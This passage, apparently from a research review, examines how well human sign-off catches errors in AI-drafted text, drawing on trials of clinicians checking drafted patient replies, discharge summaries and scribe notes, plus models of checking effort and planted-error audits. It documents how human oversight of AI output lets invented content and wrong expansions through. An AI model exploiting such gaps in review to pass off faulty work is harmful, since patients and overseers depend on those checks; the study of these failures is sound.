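where R is the time it takes to repair an error that the reviewer finds. The left side is the share of items that go out with an undetected error. The right side does not contain p, so as long as checking is worthwhile at all, this share stays the same however good the AI model is. A better model saves the reviewer time without reducing the number of faults that reach people.

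In Lijo's example, the average search time is five minutes, the repair time is ten and the loss is 600, so the reviewer should stop checking when the error rate is below about 0.85%. This assumes that the reviewer counts the whole loss. A reviewer who bears only 60 of the 600 minutes would stop checking below a rate of 5 / (60 − 10) = 10%, which is almost twelve times as high.

Reviewers also need to know how often the system is wrong. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes the model to be ten times more reliable than it is can appear to save about 12 minutes per item, but wastes 33.5 minutes of everyone's time once the extra errors are counted. A reviewer who believes the model to be ten times less reliable than it is wastes only about seven minutes. An office would need to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%. Few offices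 are likely to test a drafting tool that thoroughly before they relax their checks.

Paying reviewers for accuracy becomes more expensive as the AI improves, as Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If an employer pays a fixed bonus for each correct item, the pay needed to keep a reviewer checking rises at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the minimum. More complicated rules based on accuracy can slow the increase but cannot stop it.

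Their remedy is to plant errors and pay a bonus for catching them. If the housing office planted errors in 5% of letters, and clerks lost as much by missing a planted error as by missing a real one, almost 10% of letters would contain an error and checking would again be worth about 3.5 minutes. The proof assumes that reviewers know the error rates and weigh them rationally. Yin and colleagues caution that planted errors need to resemble the model's natural mistakes. Epping's field experiment offers some support from real people, since those who encountered more known cases of cancer missed fewer of the others.

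### When skipping the check is reasonable

On the cost-benefit account, some of what researchers call automation bias may be a sensible use of limited time. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to rely on a machine by weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI.

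People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, and when the AI's explanation was easy to check. In the clearest version, the AI's proposed path turned blue after it went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. This suggests that people will reject a machine's answer when they can immediately see that it is wrong, but errors in real documents are seldom so obvious.

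Beck and colleagues found that a bonus had no effect, which seems to contradict the cost-benefit account. But they offered £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of participants, an average of 7.5 pence per person for ten tables, and people may not have expected to win it. Money also cannot help someone who does not understand the rules for a valid figure. Another part of the same experiment fits the account better. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and this small extra task made them reject fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the researchers found no difference after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

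Interviewees in Dissanayake and colleagues' study described making this kind of choice. They checked AI output more carefully when the stakes were high and less carefully when they were short of time or the tool had been doing well. One admitted that accepting output unread was "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness, but another said that, when busy, they might not realise they were doing it.

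A reviewer's confidence helps to show whether they chose to skip a check or missed an error through bias. Someone who decides to skip a check should know that they might have missed something. The programmers who checked their work badly still felt sure of it, so they had not knowingly traded accuracy for time. Misreading evidence already on the screen does not save time either, so at least some misses are failures of judgement.

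Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate the problem for work in which mistakes have consequences. The students in Lyell's study treated imaginary patients and received two cinema vouchers for taking part, so they lost nothing by prescribing wrongly. But a clerk who never hears from the people who receive faulty letters is in much the same position. Skipping a check can be rational for that clerk and still be unacceptable to the tenant. The organisation then needs to make checking quicker or make errors matter more to the person who approves the letters, and telling clerks about automation bias would do neither.

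### What training has achieved

Attempts to counter automation bias have had little success, according to a review of earlier research by Lyell and colleagues. These included training people about the bias, exposing them to failures of the automation and prompting them to verify its output. General experience is not enough either, since wrong ratings misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment.

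*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a more recent trial, which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what AI models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

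Three physicians scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some faulty ones scored 73.3%. In the preprint, the gap after statistical adjustment was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases in which doctors put the right diagnosis first was 18.3 points lower in the group with faulty recommendations, also after adjustment (10.0 to 26.6).

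The interval for the main result is probably too narrow. It is about as wide as one would expect if 264 different doctors had made one diagnosis each, but each doctor made six. Still, the gap is large enough that it would probably remain under a more cautious calculation. The average may also understate the effect of a faulty recommendation, because the recommendations for only three of the six patients contained errors. If scores for the other three did not change, the drop on the faulty cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reported that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT at all, and the rest could hardly have been misled by it.

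The trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled, but not whether the course helped them. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), every doctor completed the training before the researchers assigned them to a group. There was no untrained group, so the drop might have been larger without the course, or the same. There was also no group without AI, so the trial cannot show whether faulty advice left doctors worse off than no advice. The same team's later trial of warning cues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), also included only doctors with AI training.

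The cost-benefit formula suggests that training is most likely to work if it teaches reviewers the rules an output must satisfy and where to look for a particular tool's usual mistakes, because this could raise d, the chance of finding an error. Beck's participants caught 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules, which left them the most room to improve on that type. A general course on AI's weaknesses may correct a reviewer's estimate of p, the chance of an error, but it does not make checking quicker or increase the reviewer's stake in the result. Testing whether training in the rules and a tool's usual mistakes works would require a trial that randomly assigns some reviewers to it and counts the errors each group misses.

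## What happens when clinicians check drafted replies before sending them?

Hospital inboxes let researchers see what professionals do with machine-written text in their ordinary work. Most American health systems have a patient portal, a secure website or app where patients write to their doctors between visits. Message volume rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Several hospital groups have responded by using a language model to draft replies.

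*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes how physicians at UC San Diego Health handled drafted replies in 2023. When a patient wrote about a refill, a test result, paperwork or a general question, a draft reply appeared in the physician's inbox, usually within a minute. The physician could click "Start with Draft" to edit and send it, or "Start Blank Reply" to write a new one. Nothing went to the patient until the physician sent it. Replies that began as drafts included, by default, a line saying the physician had "reviewed and edited" the message. One draft reprinted in the paper already contained that line before any physician had edited it.

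Three measures of this kind of review are easy to confuse.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Use rate | The share of available drafts that clinicians choose to start from |
| Edit rate | The share of those drafts that clinicians change, or how much of the text they change |
| Miss rate | The share of faulty drafts whose faults reach the patient |

Only the miss rate, the share of faulty drafts that clinicians send without correcting the error, shows how well review works as a safeguard. Clinicians may discard a sound draft or edit a faulty one without fixing its error, so a use rate of 20% does not mean that the other 80% of drafts were faulty, and an edit rate of 90% does not mean that clinicians caught 90% of errors. The miss rate is also the hardest of these rates to measure, because someone other than the reviewing clinician has to find the faulty drafts.

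### How often clinicians start from the draft

Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of AI-drafted replies, seven of them in live hospital systems. All seven used GPT-4 inside Epic, a widely used medical records system. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians at the University of Colorado used the drafts 12% of the time. The rate was 20% in a pilot with 162 clinicians. In another deployment it was 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a follow-up that added 17 nurses. The review's summary says that average use was no higher than 20%, but that leaves out the follow-up.

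In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 staff at NYU Langone Health in New York from October 2023 to August 2024, when patients sent more than 55,000 messages. Staff used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies, and the rate rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its instructions to the model. The software drafted a reply to every message, but staff never replied to 80% of them. The 19.4% presumably counts only messages that staff answered. If so, staff used fewer than 4% of all drafts and had to read or ignore the rest.

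Use was much higher in a Dutch hospital, where clinicians chose the draft as a template 58% of the time (Bootsma-Robroeks et al., 2025, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*).

Discarding a draft can be a form of review, although Hu and colleagues treat low use of drafts as limited adoption. A clinician who reads a draft, sees that it is wrong and starts a blank reply has stopped an error, but the logs record the same click from a clinician who never read the draft. The draft's wording stays out of the message in both cases, but a clinician who has just read bad advice may still repeat some of it.

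### Whether the drafts save time

In the most careful of these tests, Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who did not take part. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased the time physicians spent reading messages by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%). Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance, and replies became 17.9% longer. The analysis included replies that physicians wrote without the draft, so it measures the effect of having drafts available and probably understates the effect of using one.

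For physicians who got drafts immediately, the median time between opening a message and starting a reply rose from 26 seconds to 31. One draft reprinted in the study is 103 words long, which takes about 25 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. Five extra seconds is enough to skim a draft and decide whether it looks usable, but not to check it against the patient's record. Physicians who chose the draft may have read it properly afterwards, when the software counted their time as writing.

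At NYU, replies that began from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 seconds for those written from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But staff chose which drafts to use, and may have used them for easier messages. NYU Tandon also reports that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out the gain. In the Dutch hospital, too, clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft wrote faster, but they spent longer reading, so their total time was about the same.

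Clinicians may still find the work easier. In the pilot with 162 clinicians, reply times did not change, but the 73 who answered surveys reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. This may be because editing a reply takes less effort than writing one. But writing a reply also makes a doctor decide what they think, so some of the effort saved may have helped protect the patient.

### How much clinicians change

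In the deployment that began with a use rate of 17.5%, clinicians used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Hu and colleagues' wording suggests that this is a share of all drafts. If so, clinicians sent about 15% of the drafts they started from almost as the model wrote them (2.6 ÷ 17.5). A later review of 35 studies of drafted replies, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also reports that drafts in live pilots almost always needed editing before clinicians sent them.

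Many of these edits were light. When clinicians in the Dutch hospital kept more than a tenth of a draft, about 86% of its words appeared in the message they sent. This figure overstates how much of the advice survived, because it includes common words that a doctor would have typed anyway. Still, it suggests that clinicians tended either to reject a draft or to keep most of it, so a fault they miss in that first quick decision may get little further scrutiny.

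How much a clinician edits a draft is a poor guide to how important the edits are. In one of Tai-Seale and colleagues' examples, a patient on a weight-loss drug wrote that the pharmacy stocked a 1.75 mg dose, and the draft offered to write a new prescription for it. The physician kept most of the text, including the greeting and the remarks about the patient's trip to Thailand, but replaced the offer with a concern about the strength of the dose and its side effects. This was the most important edit, but counting the changed words would not distinguish it from a change of tone.

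Editing also reflects personal preference. The evidence comes from Dartmouth, where Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians from 2020 to 2024 for *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* A July 2026 Dartmouth press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a portal that uses AI to draft replies, but the hospital did not allow the models on live messages, and no clinician reviewed a draft in the course of the work. The researchers instead used about 144,000 of the exchanges as training data and compared model drafts with clinicians' replies on test sets of 100 to 300 messages.

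Researchers had another model match the sentences in each draft with those in the clinician's reply, and count what the clinician would have to add or delete. The best drafts would have reduced this editing by 25% to 26%. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the reduction was 24%. Most of the editing that the models' drafts would need, a colleague's message would therefore need too, at least on this test set of 100 partly synthetic messages.

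*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) reports a simulation in which doctors supervised AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot. The doctors accepted 93.3% of its messages to patients, with or without edits. They judged that 55% of its messages needed no clinically significant edits, compared with 58.3% of messages written by human physicians. An edit rate of 40% or 50% can therefore be normal when one professional reviews another's text.

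Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the Dartmouth study, estimates that drafts will save substantial time only once clinicians have to edit less than 30% of the content. At 75%, writing from scratch may be quicker. This editing time resembles the effort of checking in the economic models above. When a draft needs a lot of work, discarding it is quicker, and a reviewer who discards it does not need to find every error.

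### Questions that the draft leaves out

Many of the weaknesses in these drafts are omissions. The smaller models that Seegmiller and colleagues tested tended to answer when a clinician would first have found out more. In the Dartmouth data, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%, while the models, when given no special instructions, did so in 2% and 5% of drafts. The drafts gave a medical assessment 89% of the time, compared with 34% for clinicians, and proposed treatment 82% of the time, compared with 19%.

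In an example from Dartmouth's press release, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The draft reads like a reasonable answer to her message, so a reviewer could approve it without noticing the missing question. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (2025), an analysis of drafts for primary care doctors, found weaknesses in how the drafts gathered information in 37.4% of 139 general messages.

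Instructions can reduce the problem. When the researchers gave the same models a description of what good replies contain, 26% of drafts included questions about symptoms. Clinicians' own replies are an imperfect standard, since a busy doctor may omit a useful question.

### Replies that come to resemble the draft

*The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on how drafts affect what doctors write. In 2023, six radiation oncologists in Boston first answered simulated messages from cancer patients by hand, then edited replies drafted by GPT-4 until they were fit to send. There were 100 messages, and each doctor assessed 26.

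Handwritten replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited replies 160. The edited replies were much closer in content to the drafts than to the handwritten replies. Advice to come in for an examination was less common in the drafts than in the handwritten replies, while explanations of the condition and how to manage it at home were more common. Doctors also agreed more on the clinical content of a reply when they edited drafts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.10 for handwritten replies and 0.52 for edited ones.

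Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors were anchoring on the draft and adopting its assessment instead of using it to express their own. That fits the results, but part of the change has a less worrying explanation. A doctor who types 34 words leaves out much that they would agree with, so keeping three paragraphs of sound advice shows only that including it took no effort. Closer agreement among the doctors also does not show that the replies got worse, because doctors who barely agreed when writing by hand cannot all have been giving the best answer.

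The shift away from telling patients to come in is more worrying than a change in length, because it affects a clinical decision. If a doctor would have asked a patient to come in but sends a draft that does not, the draft has changed the patient's care. The experiment compared the overall mix of content, not individual decisions, so it cannot show how often this happened.

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in mid-2025. Three surgeons answered each question, one by writing from scratch, one by editing a draft from GPT-4o, and one by giving the model instructions to revise its draft. When editing directly, surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. Unlike clinicians using live systems, they could not discard a draft, which may be one reason they left so many unchanged.

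One surgeon kept a draft's advice that patients could wash their hair a week after surgery, although he would normally tell them to wait two weeks. He explained that the draft was "not completely wrong" and that he had edited only where he strongly disagreed. He had noticed the difference but held the machine's text to a lower standard than his own. Someone reviewing a draft can end up asking only whether it is bad enough to change, rather than what the patient should do.

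The surgeons did correct clear mistakes. One draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye during the operation, and a surgeon changed this to say that some steps use needles. Another objected to advice to fast for six hours, because cataract patients usually have a local anaesthetic and need to fast for only two.

In the study, surgeons spent an average of about 21 seconds on each draft they left unedited. These drafts were roughly 60 words long, which takes about 15 seconds to read. That leaves little time to evaluate the reply, though an experienced surgeon may not need much for a routine question about swimming or eye drops.

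### How many faults reach patients

In Chen and colleagues' best-known result, the six oncologists judged in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) that a draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one that it could cause death. Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong about how urgent the patient's problem was. The doctors thought that 58% of the drafts needed no editing, according to TechTarget's *Gen AI patient portal messages OK, but need human review*.

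These figures describe drafts before review, so the 7% is the error rate of the drafts, not the rate at which reviewers missed errors. The doctors who rated the risks also edited the drafts, so they presumably fixed the dangers they reported. A danger that none of them noticed would not appear in the count. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the 7% should not be read as an estimate for current systems.

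In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a separate team at Stanford had a physician review 100 drafts from real use alongside the patients' records. The physician found at least one error in 57 of them, mostly in clinical reasoning. Software had already flagged half of the 100 drafts as faulty, so the error rate across all drafts was probably lower. One physician's labels are also a weak standard, given how much clinicians disagreed about replies in the Boston and Dartmouth studies.

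The Stanford team could have measured a miss rate, meaning how often faults in the drafts remain in the replies clinicians send. Its archive contains about 147,000 patient messages, each with the model's draft and the clinician's reply, so a second physician could check whether each fault in a draft remained in the reply. The team instead studied how well software detects faults in the drafts. Hu and colleagues sorted the outcomes measured in their 23 studies into five groups, none of which is a miss rate.

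Sharma and colleagues came closer, because other surgeons rated the finished answers without being told how each had been produced. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 of the directly edited drafts and 5 of those revised by instruction. So reviewed drafts were safer than answers written from scratch, at least for common questions that did not depend on a patient's record. The answers written from scratch averaged only 90 characters, and a very short answer can be risky because of what it omits. The raters may have guessed which answers came from a machine, since those were nearly four times as long. They also did not rate the original drafts, so the experiment cannot show how much the surgeons' editing contributed to safety.

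Combining the use rate with the care that clinicians take in editing shows why the measures need to stay separate. For drafted replies,

miss rate = share of faulty drafts that clinicians use × share of those whose fault survives editing

In a hypothetical hospital, a model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are faulty. Clinicians use 20% of drafts, good and bad alike, and editing fixes half of the faulty ones they use. Then 100 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 10 faulty drafts reach patients, a miss rate of 10%. If clinicians use 58% of drafts, as in the Dutch hospital, and edit just as carefully, 29 reach patients. Clinicians who are good at spotting faulty drafts would do better. But a hospital that encourages its staff to use more drafts may be removing its most effective check, which is clinicians choosing not to use a draft, even if they edit as carefully as before. The comparison leaves out errors in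 the replies that clinicians write themselves, which Sharma and colleagues' results suggest can be common.

Better models will probably raise use rates. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. They preferred drafts from two hospital-managed models to those from Epic's built-in tool, and thought the preferred drafts would need less editing. Low use in the early deployments may partly reflect weak drafts. The improvement was largest in completeness and empathy, and smaller in correctness. If the error rate in the example fell from 10% to 8% while use rose from 20% to 58%, and clinicians still missed half of the faulty drafts, about 23 would reach patients instead of 10 (1,000 × 0.08 × 0.58 × 0.50). To keep the number at 10, clinicians would have to catch nearly four in five faulty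 drafts, though they would have fewer reasons to look closely.

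## How well does sign-off protect official records?

A reply to a patient goes to one person, who can write back if something looks wrong, but a record stays on file and is used later by people who were not there, such as a family doctor taking over after a hospital stay, a judge hearing an asylum appeal, or a jury. In their review of drafted replies, Hu and colleagues found no study that measured how many faults remain after a person checks the draft. A hospital trial has now counted the remaining faults in discharge papers, which tell the family and the next doctor what happened to a patient.

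### Two kinds of error in the same drafts

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that researchers posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026. They randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to two groups. For one group, staff assembled the discharge papers from templates, as usual. For the other, a language model running on the hospital's own computers drafted the papers, and a doctor reviewed and signed them. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

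The researchers counted two kinds of error. An unsupported addition is a statement with no basis in the child's notes. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is shorthand that the model spelled out as the wrong term. In an invented example, "MS" in a note means mitral stenosis, a heart condition, but the draft says multiple sclerosis.

| Error in the draft | Number | Corrected by doctors | Left in the signed record | Miss rate |
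|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 | 18% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 | 73% |
| Both | 44 | 24 | 20 | 45% |

The counts are small, but the gap is too wide to explain by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 7–39% for additions and about 52–87% for abbreviations. These intervals assume that the errors are independent. If the model repeatedly got the same few abbreviations wrong, the second rate may reflect those abbreviations more than abbreviations in general.

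Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%), but a draft counts as edited whether the doctor corrected a diagnosis or a comma. A hospital that tracked only this edit rate would probably conclude that its doctors were reading carefully, yet 16 wrong expansions survived. Doctors left only ten drafts unchanged, so unless some of those contained more than one wrong expansion, at least six of the 16 errors were in documents that a doctor had edited and signed.

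Even the combined miss rate of 45% can mislead, because it depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a better model made half as many unsupported additions and the same number of abbreviation errors. Equally careful doctors would then miss 2 of 11 additions and 16 of 22 abbreviation errors. The combined rate would rise to 55%, although fewer errors reached the record.

A doctor who has just examined a child knows what was done, so an invented test or symptom stands out. Wrongly expanded shorthand is harder to spot because the error is a real medical term where one belongs, and the note no longer shows the original shorthand. The doctor may also read the term they expect, like participants in earlier experiments who looked at the evidence without taking it in. Some doctors may have noticed the wrong term but thought it too minor to fix. The counts are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

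Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, but finding no serious errors in 58 AI-drafted records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Families understood their child's papers equally well in both groups. The trial took place in one hospital. It did not follow the children's health afterwards, so it cannot show whether the remaining errors caused harm later, when a doctor who had never met the child read the file. That doctor would have recognised "MS" as ambiguous but would have no reason to doubt the spelled-out term.

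Yesil recommends that hospitals compare unedited drafts with the signed versions to find errors that remain after signing. The researchers could calculate a miss rate only because they had both versions.

### Whether editing improves a draft

Sign-off is supposed to make a record better than the draft, but two experiments on discharge documents reached opposite results. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency doctors in Seoul write notes for 50 past cases manually and then, after an hour's break, edit AI drafts for the same cases. Three other doctors rated all the notes without knowing how they were written. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomly assigned 21 doctors in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital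 to edit AI drafts or write from scratch for six simulated patients. Four withdrew before starting, and the other 17 completed the study.

| Average rating | Written by hand | Raw AI draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, completeness (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Seoul, correctness (1 to 5) | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Seoul, conciseness (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Kyoto, discharge summaries, overall (0 to 10) | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
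| Kyoto, referral letters, overall (0 to 10) | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

In Seoul, the edited notes were shorter than the raw drafts and were rated slightly less complete and less correct. The loss is small and may not be real, because raters saw each raw draft six times, once beside each doctor's notes, and might have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only each rater's first look at a case, the edited notes and the raw drafts differed only in conciseness. The raters also agreed poorly about correctness. The doctors' editing seems to have improved the style and done little for the content.

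In Kyoto, the same kind of review raised the summaries' scores by almost two points and the referral letters' scores by nearly three. Only one ophthalmologist rated each case. When asked to guess how each document had been produced, the raters correctly identified the edited ones more than half the time, compared with about a third expected by chance from three possible answers. Some raters' opinions of AI may therefore have affected their scores.

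The quality of the drafts probably explains much of the difference. Song and colleagues trained their model on medical text and 592 of the hospital's discharge cases, and its raw drafts scored higher than the doctors' notes for completeness and correctness. The Kyoto system used a small general-purpose model to fill in templates, and its drafts scored lower than the doctors' documents. An editor can add more to a weak draft and can delete more good material by mistake from a strong one.

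The time doctors spent suggests the same thing. In Seoul, the median note took 32 seconds with a draft, down from 69.5 by hand. In Kyoto, the average summary took more than six minutes with a draft, about a minute less than by hand, though this could be due to chance. Editing the referral letters took about 53 seconds longer than writing them, which could also be due to chance. The Kyoto doctors had a longer task, but they also had time to check the drafts.

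The Seoul team found six omissions and one invention in its 50 raw drafts. The invention was a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the one who did not was the least experienced. One in six is close to the 18% miss rate for unsupported additions in the children's trial, but it comes from a single error, and the doctors had written up the same patient by hand earlier that day.

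Song and colleagues checked whether doctors had included the omitted items in their handwritten notes. The doctors had left them out in 21 of 36 instances, and the researchers concluded that the items were probably unimportant. That may be right, but a doctor who would not think to write something down is also unlikely to notice that a draft lacks it. The researchers did not count how often doctors restored the missing items when editing the drafts, so the experiment has no miss rate for omissions.

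Heavy editing does not necessarily mean that a draft was poor, as the comparisons of drafted replies with colleagues' messages showed. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital stays to meet a quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the text written by a model and 44.8% of the text written by other physicians.

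### Signing for a patient the doctor barely knows

Emergency doctors write up patients they have just treated, but the doctor who signs a discharge summary on a hospital ward may have met the patient only that morning, after two weeks of care by several colleagues. The AI draft is most useful in this situation, and the doctor is least able to check it from memory.

Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot on a 24-bed unit from August to October 2025. Each morning, 11 physicians received an e-mail with an AI-written summary of each patient's stay, which they could use or ignore. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the system produced 1,274 summaries over ten weeks and that physicians used its text in 57% of 384 discharges. Physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported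 omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two.

These figures describe drafts before editing, and physicians chose which drafts to comment on. They gave feedback on 88 of the 219 summaries they had used but only 12 of the 165 they had not. If they discarded the worst drafts, the true error rates were higher. The researchers wrote that omissions "were identifiable during physician review", but the 25 they counted were only those that a physician had noticed.

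Most of the missing content concerned stable long-term conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, or details that deserved more emphasis. Doubts are easy to lose in a summary, and without them the next doctor may treat a provisional diagnosis as settled. In the one case that a physician rated as likely to cause moderate harm, the summary recorded that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the nine-day treatment was complete and that the tablets were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Every statement was true, but a family doctor could have concluded that the treatment was still going on. Two independent reviewers judged that this summary posed no risk, so professionals can disagree about whether an omission matters even when they know what is missing.

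April Liang, a Stanford physician who co-wrote the study, found the drafts most helpful for complex patients whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew attention to a patient's anaemia, which was not the reason for the stay but was something the family doctor needed to know about. Liang said the summaries highlighted things she "wasn't fully aware of". A physician who has just met a patient can benefit from what the draft includes, but would have to read the whole chart to notice what it leaves out.

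The physicians also misjudged how much time the tool saved them. Nearly a third thought it saved more than 15 minutes per summary, but the logs showed an average saving of 2.9 minutes, which could be due to chance. Their own reports of how thoroughly they check drafts may be just as unreliable.

Doctors' own summaries are also a weak standard for judging AI drafts. Researchers at Imperial College London gave 12 doctors summaries of 1,294 real hospital stays, half written by AI and half by the original doctors, without saying which were which. According to the college's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, the reviewers would have approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of those written by clinicians. They also rated the AI summaries as less likely to contain harmful gaps or mistakes, although some did contain incorrect information. On these figures,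 a hospital that rejected AI drafts because some need more than minor changes would be keeping a process that produces more such summaries.

However, a doctor's approval may itself be unreliable. Hiding the author removes any deference to the machine, but it does not help a doctor spot a plausible mistake in fluent text. The doctors in the children's trial also approved the 16 wrong expansions. The 92% is the share of drafts that looked right to a doctor, and the share that were right could be lower. The same is true of the 70%, although clinicians' errors may be easier to see because their prose is rougher.

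In a Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians assessed 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written which. They favoured the physicians' versions. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%, and they rejected nine AI summaries. The AI summaries were shorter and less complete but about equally correct. Differences in hospitals, models or questions could explain why this result conflicts with Imperial's. The Dutch physicians' summaries also received near-perfect scores, which left the model little room to do better.

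A hospital may also struggle to tell which of its records came from a machine. In *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026) reported that doctors in a Dutch academic hospital copied AI text in 58.5% of admissions, but the researchers could trace it in only 29.1% of final letters. Doctors may have rewritten the rest or decided not to use it. Someone who later searched for AI errors would recognise only about half of the letters for which doctors had copied AI text.

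### Notes written from a recorded consultation

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation, transcribes it and writes the clinical note, which the clinician reviews and signs. This note should be easier to check than a discharge summary, because the clinician took part in the conversation.

AI drafts still need human review. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork, cites a pilot in which researchers examined 356 AI scribe notes. They found omissions in 18% of the notes and invented content in 11.5%. In 5.3%, or about 19 notes, an error could have caused serious or imminent harm if nobody had corrected it. Clinicians edited a median of 9% of the text per note.

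Nine percent of a 300-word note is 27 words, enough to correct a dangerous dose or just tidy two sentences. The error rates are for the notes before correction, so neither figure shows how many of the 19 dangerous errors stayed in the record.

Clinicians' edits give a better idea of what they look for. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, a qualitative analysis of edits, reports frequent changes to names, doses and details of tests, some of which may have corrected the software's mistakes. Clinicians also turned paragraphs into lists, moved information between sections and cut repetition. In the interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described making notes look professional, replacing everyday words with medical terms and shortening wordy drafts. One said that a note "shouldn't read like a transcript".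 An edit log therefore mixes safety corrections with style changes, and the style changes may well account for most of the edited words.

Family doctors in *Ambient scribe in general practice* said they had to adjust nearly every summary. Almost all of them reported that the software got the physical examination wrong, so they typed that part themselves. A microphone cannot record what a doctor sees or feels unless the doctor says it aloud. This error is fairly safe because it is regular, so the doctors knew which section to distrust. Several also reported that the summaries occasionally left out a risk factor, and those omissions follow no such pattern. One doctor kept taking his own notes because he could not rely on the system. He could compare them with the draft, which probably made him better able to catch omissions than his colleagues, but he also gave up much of the time the scribe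 was supposed to save.

Sim and colleagues' eyewitness experiment showed that memory alone is a weak check. A doctor who signs the morning's notes in the evening has had less time to forget than those witnesses, but may have seen twenty other patients in between.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

People who claim asylum in the United Kingdom explain in an interview why they fear returning home. A Home Office official then decides the claim, using the transcript and information about their home country. An official who finds even a small inconsistency may disbelieve the whole account.

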